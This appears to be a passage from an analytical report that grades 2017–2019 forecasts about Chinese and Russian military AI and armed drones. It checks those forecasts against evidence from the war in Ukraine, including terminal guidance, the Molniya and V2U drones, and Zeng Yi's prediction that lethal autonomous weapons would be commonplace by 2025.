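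The count is less clear than it seems. Her references include two papers on tracking hypersonic vehicles, which is mainly a problem for the side trying to shoot them down. Researchers at an air and missile defence school co-wrote one of the two. A collection of papers about building gliders will also naturally contain little about stopping them, since missile defence specialists may publish that work under other headings.

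Even a correct count would not show that China had changed its policy. Under active defence, China promises not to attack first but to strike back if attacked. A country that intends only to strike back still needs missiles that can get past the enemy's defences. Saalman notes that Chinese researchers tended to doubt whether their forces could detect an incoming strike and retaliate. That doubt is a good reason to build gliders even with no plan to strike first.

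She also saw a "strong potential" for the gliders to carry nuclear warheads, based partly on conversations with PLA generals. She could not tell from the technical papers whether they would, because the equations for steering a glider are much the same whatever it carries.

### Help from private companies

Kania thought military-civil fusion could let the PLA take full advantage of private companies' AI work, and gave several examples. The speech-recognition company iFlytek received a licence for military work in 2014 and was apparently developing a voice module with the PLA. A PLA regional command near North Korea used machine translation from the company YaTrans. In January 2018 a CETC institute and Baidu set up a joint laboratory for command systems.

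Kania also paid more attention to language technology than most writers at the time. She named translation and language processing as civilian tools that the PLA could easily adopt and was probably already using in intelligence work. Her other examples of technology that would transfer well were self-driving cars and image recognition.

Not all of Kania's cases involved private companies. Hikvision supplied video systems that the PLA used to analyse training, but she noted that it belonged to a CETC research institute, so one part of the state was buying from another. Kania also listed reasons why military-civil fusion might disappoint. The PLA preferred to buy from the defence industry, private companies struggled to meet military standards, and some did not want the work. An algorithm trained on shoppers or city streets might also need entirely new data to be useful on a battlefield.

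The examples prove that some civilian AI reached the PLA, but they do not show how much of the PLA's AI came from private companies or whether fusion worked better than American contracts with technology companies. Kania reasonably hedged the forecast with "could".

### Leapfrogging or following

Chinese officers often describe their ambition as "overtaking on a bend", and the PLA hoped AI would let it pass a stronger military that it could not otherwise catch. Kania therefore thought the PLA was unlikely to follow the American path of military modernisation, and she expected it to put particular emphasis on war games and command.

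The evidence so far points more towards the PLA following the United States. Kania acknowledged that the PLA's list of uses closely resembled American priorities. Bresnick cites CSET research which found the PLA acquiring AI for intelligence analysis, information warfare, navigation, target recognition, logistics and predictive maintenance (forecasting when equipment will break). The PLA was reportedly also developing autonomous vehicles and software to combine data from many sensors. Most of these uses would also be normal in an American military budget.

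Kania noted in 2017 that maintenance seemed to receive much less attention in Chinese sources than the other uses of AI, though she still expected AI to be useful for it. Officers write about swarms and singularities because those are interesting, but an army also has to repair thousands of vehicles. A forecaster who relies on journals will probably underestimate purchases for routine work such as maintenance.

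Like the surveillance contracts, these purchases do not show whether the systems work, and the systems have no combat record to judge by. The purchases also do not show whether soldiers have trained with the systems or trust them.

It is also hard to tell which ideas originated in China. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon's effort to regain a clear technological lead through AI and robotics. They borrowed the American terms "human in the loop" and "human on the loop", often without defining them clearly. American analysts then found these ideas in Chinese journals and urged the Pentagon to respond. Because Chinese authors had partly been summarising American plans, a reader in Washington could easily mistake their articles for evidence that the two armed forces had independently reached the same conclusion.

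Such borrowing is still evidence of what the PLA finds important, but it is poor evidence that a technology will work, because Chinese officers may be repeating mistaken American expectations.

### Grades for the military forecasts

All of these grades are new. Several are provisional because the latest evidence for them is Bresnick's study of June 2024. That study covers journal articles only up to December 2022, before Chinese developers had strong language models. The grades therefore don't account for anything the PLA has since done with such models.

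Kania expected the PLA to keep aiming at American weak points. Bresnick describes "systems warfare," which is meant to disable the networks that connect an enemy's forces, as a key PLA concept, so the PLA seems to have continued this approach.

| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kania, 2017: Chinese advances in AI will likely continue | 0.75 | Best Chinese models in December 2026 | Right, but a simple trend would have predicted it |
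| Kania, 2017: the PLA will likely use AI in unmanned systems, intelligence, war-gaming, information warfare and command | 0.75 | Known research, trials or purchases in each area | Right, but work had begun in all five by 2017 |
| Kania, 2017: Chinese drones will probably do reconnaissance, strikes, electronic warfare and relay | 0.75 | Drones in PLA service for each job | Right, but already true in 2017 |
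| Kania, 2017: AI for operational command will continue to face major challenges | 0.95 | Obstacles that Chinese experts name | Right |
| Kania, 2017: the PLA will likely keep aiming at American weak points | 0.75 | The PLA's main concepts for future war | Right, provisionally |
| Kania, 2017: the PLA is unlikely to follow the American path | 0.20 that it does | Known uses of AI in the two armed forces | Wrong, provisionally |
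| Kania, 2017: the PLA is unlikely to move imminently to full autonomy | 0.20 that it does | PLA policy and the views of Chinese experts | Right, provisionally |
| Kania, 2017: the PLA will likely be less constrained by law and ethics than the United States | 0.75 | Rules for AI weapons in both countries | Not gradable; the PLA had issued no official guidance on intelligentized warfare by June 2024 |
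| Kania, 2017: the PLA could accept taking people out of the loop more readily | – | None | Not gradable ("could") |
| Kania, 2017: the PLA may use swarms against carriers | – | None | Not gradable ("may"); tests and an exhibit show interest |
| Kania, 2017: military-civil fusion could give the PLA the benefit of private-sector AI | – | None | Not gradable ("could"); some companies were supplying it by 2017 |
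| Kania, 2017: the United States is unlikely to keep a decisive advantage in the long term | 0.20 that it does | Best models and military systems | Not yet due |
| Kania, 2017: China would remain a strategic challenge even if all technology transfer stopped | 0.95 | Chinese AI after a complete cut-off | Not gradable; the cut-off was only partial, and Chinese models stayed close |
| Saalman, 2018: China's active defence may be shifting towards offence | – | None | Not gradable ("may") |
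| Saalman, 2018: Chinese gliders have a strong potential to carry nuclear warheads | – | None | Not gradable ("potential") |

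## Forecasts drawn from weapons shown or advertised

Several judgements from 2017–2019 about Russian and Chinese armed robots relied on information from the sellers, who provide most of what is public about a new weapon. A prototype, unlike an article in a military journal, shows that somebody has built something, but companies exhibit weapons to win orders. The war in Ukraine has since shown which kinds of unmanned weapon work in combat.

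### The robot tank in Syria

The Uran-9 is a remote-controlled, 12-ton tracked vehicle with a 30-millimetre cannon, machine guns and missiles. According to *From Hype to Humiliation*, published by the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, it has only a limited ability to find and attack targets by itself. Russia had promoted the vehicle for two years when a deputy defence minister confirmed in 2018 that the army had tried it in Syria. *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots* (Bendett, 2018) describes what went wrong, using a conference report by Andrei Anisimov, a researcher at a Russian Defence Ministry institute.

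The Uran-9's designers intended it to work up to three kilometres from its operator, but its range among low buildings in Syria was 300 to 500 metres. Operators lost control of the vehicle 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* adds that the cannon fired late six times and failed completely once. The vehicle could fire only when stationary because its weapons and sights were not stabilised.

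Bendett pointed out that signs of this last problem had already appeared in a promotional video. In the video, the Uran-9 fired its machine guns on the move but its cannon only when parked, and the test range was an open field with few obstacles. He called the vehicle a test bed that needed much more work, and wrote that Russian manufacturers, like American ones, sometimes talked up products not yet proven in battle.

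The army adopted the Uran-9 anyway, about six months after the failures became public, according to Task & Purpose. This official step does not show that the engineers had fixed anything. The Uran-9 has played no documented part in the fighting in Ukraine, so Bendett's judgement has held up.

By Bendett's account, Anisimov also forecast that unmanned systems would not be effective in combat for the next 10 to 15 years. This was too sweeping even in 2018, because Russian drones were already flying more reconnaissance hours in Syria than manned aircraft. But Anisimov was mainly discussing ground robots, and he suggested using the existing ones for single attacks on fixed, well-defended positions. Treating robots as expendable turned out to be a much better idea than building small tanks.

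### Announcements from Russian companies

In 2017 the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov announced a "fully automated combat module", a gun mount that would use a neural network to identify targets and decide whether to fire. The Congressional Research Service repeated in a 2019 briefing that Russia had reportedly built a module for ground vehicles that could identify targets by itself and potentially attack them. It also cited analysts who doubted that Russia would make much progress in AI.

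Early in the full-scale war, CSIS's *Russia Probably Has Not Used AI-Enabled Weapons in Ukraine* noted Kalashnikov's earlier announcement but found little reason to think Russia was using such weapons yet. It warned that Russia had the intent, and probably the means, to deploy autonomous weapons if the war dragged on. This was a good warning, but it came too late to be graded with the 2017–2019 forecasts.

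The AI from Kalashnikov's group that reached combat was less dramatic. ZALA, a drone company linked to Kalashnikov, makes the Lancet, a loitering munition (an expendable drone that searches for a target and dives into it). *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) cites a Lancet operator who said he could switch on a feature called "Ira" to guide the final approach. Bondar traced the name to IRRA, ZALA's civilian software for jobs such as inspecting pipelines and spotting fires. But Ukrainian specialists who watched footage of a Lancet attacking a fast sea drone thought a person had probably steered it all the way.

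The Okhotnik, a stealthy jet drone about the size of a fighter, first flew in August 2019, after most of the reports came out. In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot one down over eastern Ukraine, apparently after operators lost control of the drone.

Another showcase company, Kronshtadt, presented a large combat drone called Grom in 2021 and said it would direct a swarm of up to ten smaller drones. Grom was still in development in 2024, and Bondar found no evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. By August 2025, industry observers thought Kronshtadt was heading for bankruptcy. Russia has been willing to try half-finished weapons in Ukraine, so the apparent absence of these swarms from combat there is fairly strong evidence that they do not work.

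### A drone made of foam and plywood

Volunteers and civilian engineers designed the Molniya, one of Russia's most successful drones, in garage workshops. It is a small foam-and-plywood fixed-wing aircraft that flies into its target. It reached the front by May 2024, and the government then paid for mass production.

The simplest Molniya reportedly cost about $300 at first, and a reconnaissance version with better cameras and a satellite link costs about $5,000. A Lancet costs an estimated $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of the twin-engined Molniya-2 and about 400 Lancets.

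Ukraine's output of cheap drones grew even faster. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year, which pilots steer through a camera on the nose. Ukraine allocated about 30 billion euros for 2026 to buy nine million drones of all kinds, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

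Most of these drones are more like guided ammunition than like the robot soldiers displayed at trade shows. They are cheap enough that an army can afford to lose several for each one that hits its target.

### The last 500 metres

These drones acquired AI mainly because of radio jamming. A pilot has to receive video from the drone and send commands back, and an enemy can drown out both signals with radio noise. The link is also weakest near the target, where the drone is low and far from its pilot.

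The usual solution is terminal guidance, in which an onboard computer takes over at the end of the flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and marks a target on the screen. The computer then finds the target in each new camera image and steers the drone towards it, so the attack continues even if the link to the pilot fails.

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a Ukrainian drone with this equipment. The pilot selected a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, waited for a signal that the drone had locked on, and let go of the controls. The drone then flew to the car by itself. The computer can take over for the last 500 metres, and dozens of Ukrainian units use the system.

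The Molniya's basic version is cruder. It follows a moving object that stands out from the background but does not recognise what the object is. Bondar reports that every mass-produced Molniya now has at least this tracking feature.

Guidance of this kind makes a large difference. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. If each drone succeeds with probability p, then:

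Average number of drones per successful strike = 1 / p

An army therefore needs five to ten drones per success without the technology and one or two with it. This estimate is generous because Ukrainian forces counted a strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target as a success.

When terminal guidance became common is less clear. Business Insider's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI* cites the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, as finding that neither side was yet fielding AI drones at scale in mid-2025. But *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates the large-scale use of terminal guidance on Ukrainian FPV drones to 2025, and the Molniya figures suggest the same for Russia.

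Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* uses the term for systems that can pick targets themselves, and describes drones that need a person to identify the target as having only "machine learning" features. The technology was also spreading quickly, so a statement that was true in June could be out of date by December.

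By 2026 larger drones also had terminal guidance. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, describes weapons such as the American-developed Hornet, which can fly 30 to 200 kilometres and home in on targets partly by themselves. Analysts counted 130 strikes on Russian supply vehicles by drones in this range class in May 2026. That is few compared with the millions of drones Ukraine buys, but each strike hit a vehicle far behind the front, where FPV drones seldom reach.

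### Drones that choose their own targets

The evidence for weapons that select a target without a person is thinner, and nearly all of it comes from Ukraine.

Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a New Scientist report about a one-off Ukrainian test two years earlier. A drone manufacturer confirmed that ten quadcopters had flown towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and that they killed two Russian soldiers. Like a trade-show brochure, this account comes from a company with an interest in promoting its product, although the company had less to gain from publicity about killing people without human control.

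Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) suggests that these would be the first publicly reported killings by fully autonomous drones. They may not be, because in 2021 a United Nations panel described Turkish-made drones in Libya that could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not establish that they had killed anyone.

Bondar judges that the V2U, a Russian drone, was "likely" fully autonomous in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took captured V2Us apart found no equipment for receiving an operator's commands, but they found a computer powerful enough to recognise objects. UNITED24 Media's *New Russian Attack Drone Hunts Targets Without GPS or Human Control* reports that the V2U carries over 100 gigabytes of visual data. V2Us also flew in groups and apparently used painted markings to recognise one another.

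The best-documented attack came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that investigators detected no radio signals from the group of about six. The drones contained small Nvidia computers that cost a few hundred dollars. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian Molniya drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* cites a Ukrainian defence adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, who drew the same conclusion from a recovered Molniya.

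A missing antenna shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which could still have been flying to a fixed point by comparing the ground with stored pictures. The software is stronger evidence. Ukrainian experts could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it, and they said it showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. But the reporters photographed the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people, and the interpretation of the code comes from one side in the war.

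Meduza notes that until then both armies had used machine vision at scale only for the final approach to a target. Weapons with more autonomy have appeared since. Kryzhanivska reported in December 2026 that Russian drones with autonomous guidance had struck Kyiv on the 2nd. According to the same report, some Russian designs can find, select and strike a target without an operator, using computers that cost about $100.

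### Ground robots that carry supplies

Ground robots also became common, though in a support role rather than the Uran-9's combat role. Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted over 203,000 ground-robot missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. The robots delivered supplies and brought back the wounded, which are among the most dangerous jobs at the front because drones watch every road.

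Defense One (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones and ground robots have held and even retaken territory. This counts against Anisimov's forecast well before its ten years are up, although heavy robot tanks have still done nothing comparable.

Russia still had few ground robots in 2024, and it missed its 30 percent target for robotic equipment by all but the loosest count. But the army did reorganise around drones. In November 2025 Russia announced that it had formed a separate branch for them, the Unmanned Systems Forces, more than a year after Ukraine formed its own.

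### The Blowfish and China's drone exports

The Blowfish A2 is a 38-kilogram helicopter drone made by the Chinese company Ziyan, which offers it with missiles or machine guns. Allen cited it in 2019 as an example of armed Chinese drones with "significant amounts of combat autonomy". He reported that Ziyan had sold it to the United Arab Emirates and was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. (His text dates the talks to November 2019, nine months after he published, so he probably meant November 2018.)

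Allen took his evidence of autonomy from Ziyan's website, where the company wrote that the drone "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including precision strikes. That could mean that the drone chooses its own targets, or that it flies a planned route and fires at coordinates somebody has entered.

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, warned that Chinese companies were selling drones in the Middle East "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including targeted strikes. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, thought Esper probably meant Ziyan, so he and Allen may have been relying on the same advertisement. Esper accurately reported what the sellers claimed, but a listener could easily have concluded that the claims were true. No well-documented case exists of a Blowfish choosing its own target in combat.

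China's important drone exports were larger, more conventional aircraft. In 2020 Kania described China as the leading exporter of medium-altitude, long-endurance drones. The main models were the Wing Loong and the CH-4, and buyers included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The CH-4's manufacturer had opened factories in Pakistan, Myanmar and Saudi Arabia. The drones were cheaper than American ones, and China would sell to governments that the United States refused.

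Crews on the ground fly these drones and choose their targets. Kania warned that nobody can tell from a drone's appearance how autonomous it is, and that a manufacturer could add autonomy to an existing model. In 2020, she found no direct evidence that the PLA had fielded a weapon that fully met the definition of an "AI weapon" in the PLA's own dictionary.

Kania's earlier chapter for the volume by Ahmed and colleagues has a similar example from the 2018 Zhuhai air show, where CETC reportedly demonstrated a command system capable of "learning independently". She rightly attributed the claim to a news report and did not base a forecast on it.

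### Whether Zeng Yi was right

The boldest dated forecast came from Zeng Yi, a senior executive at Norinco, a Chinese state-owned arms manufacturer. In October 2018, he predicted at the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Allen reported the speech, including Zeng's remark that "there will be no people fighting" on future battlefields.

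The grade depends on what counts as autonomous. The US Defense Department's rules define an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. At the United Nations in April 2018, China proposed a much narrower definition, under which the weapon must be lethal, run without any human control, be impossible to stop, kill indiscriminately, and keep learning in ways people do not expect. Kania observed that no armed force seemed to want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on it without giving anything up.

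A looser meaning, common in news reports, includes any drone that finishes an attack by itself after a person has picked the target.

| Definition | Weapons that met it by the end of 2025 | Commonplace? | Zeng's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's, 2018 | None known | No | Wrong |
| Strict: selects and attacks targets by itself | The V2U, probably, and the reported Ukrainian test | No | Wrong |
| Loose: completes the attack by itself | Molniya and many Ukrainian FPV drones | Yes, in Ukraine | Right |

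Zeng's "would" converts to a probability of 0.95, so his Brier score is 0.90 on the strict definition and less than 0.01 on the loose one. The strict score is fairer, because on the loose definition his forecast had already come true when he made it. Since the 1990s, soldiers had been firing missiles such as the American Javelin, which guides itself to a tank after its operator locks it onto the target.

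The strict definition is also awkward, because it covers some weapons that use no modern AI. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, meets the American definition because it circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects, with no person approving the attack. Zeng was presumably predicting something more versatile.

The attack in Zaporizhzhia also shows that whether a person or a machine selected a target can depend on how the target is described. According to Meduza, an operator probably programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, and the drone then picked out something there to hit, such as a propane tank. A person selected the target if it was the station, but the drone did if it was the tank. A government could therefore deny using autonomous weapons by describing its targets as places.

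The attacks Zeng forecast were still not commonplace in December 2026, so a grade of "late" would be too generous. If the attacks of 2026 continue to spread, the forecast was about a year or two early.

### Weapons the reports missed

Hardly any of the weapons that shaped the war in Ukraine appear in the 2017–2019 reports on Chinese and Russian AI. The reports contain no forecast of the millions of FPV drones, or of Russia's long-range Geran drones, which began as copies of an Iranian design. The latest model, the Geran-5, is in effect a small cruise missile with 93 foreign electronic components, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's New Geran-5 Drone Is Basically a Cruise Missile*.

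The reports also missed drones that trail a thin optical fibre. The pilot's commands travel along the fibre, so radio jamming has no effect and the drone needs no AI for its final approach. According to The Strategist, an Australian defence publication, Russia was the first to use them at scale. The fibre adds weight and limits range, which is one reason both sides still want terminal guidance.

The Lancet is a partial exception. ZALA showed it at an exhibition near Moscow in 2019, so anyone following Russian trade shows could have seen it, though robot tanks were more striking.

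Field tests and consumer drones offered better clues than the exhibitions did. The Irregular Warfare Center notes that Russia and Ukraine had both been testing small militarised drones in the field for years before February 2022. Allen wrote that commercial and military AI products were often nearly identical, and gave DJI's consumer drones as an example, but he treated DJI mainly as a successful business and the Blowfish as the weapon.

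China's main contribution to the drones in this war has probably been ordinary parts, such as the motors and batteries in the V2U. Weapons of this class also depend on American technology. Bondar found that US companies had supplied more than half of 705 AI-related components recovered from Russian unmanned systems. Forecasters in 2019 would have learned more from the prices of hobby drones and small computers than from either country's most advanced prototypes.

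### Grades for the weapons forecasts

All of these grades are new.

| Claim | Probability | Test | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bendett, 2018: the Uran-9 is a test bed that needs much more work | – | Trial results, and its later use in combat | Right |
| Anisimov, reported by Bendett, 2018: unmanned systems cannot fight effectively for the next 10–15 years | 0.95 | Effective use in combat before 2028 | Wrong; still right for heavy robot tanks |
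| Sergei Shoigu, then Russian defence minister, reported by Bendett, 2018: serial production of ground combat robots may start that year | – | None | Not gradable ("may") |
| Congressional Research Service, 2019: Russia has reportedly built a module that can identify targets and potentially attack them by itself | – | Evidence from anyone but the manufacturer | Not gradable; no independent test is public |
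| Allen, 2019: Chinese companies already sell armed drones with significant combat autonomy | – | Evidence from anyone but the manufacturer | Not gradable; the evidence was the maker's own description |
| Esper, 2019: Chinese companies sell drones advertised as fully autonomous | – | The advertisements | Right, but this does not show what the drones can do |
| Zeng, 2018: lethal autonomous weapons are commonplace by 2025 | 0.95 | Weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, in wide use by December 2025 | Wrong; right if terminal guidance counts |
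| Zeng, 2018: no people will fight on future battlefields | 0.95 | A major war without soldiers at the front | Not yet due; he gave no date |
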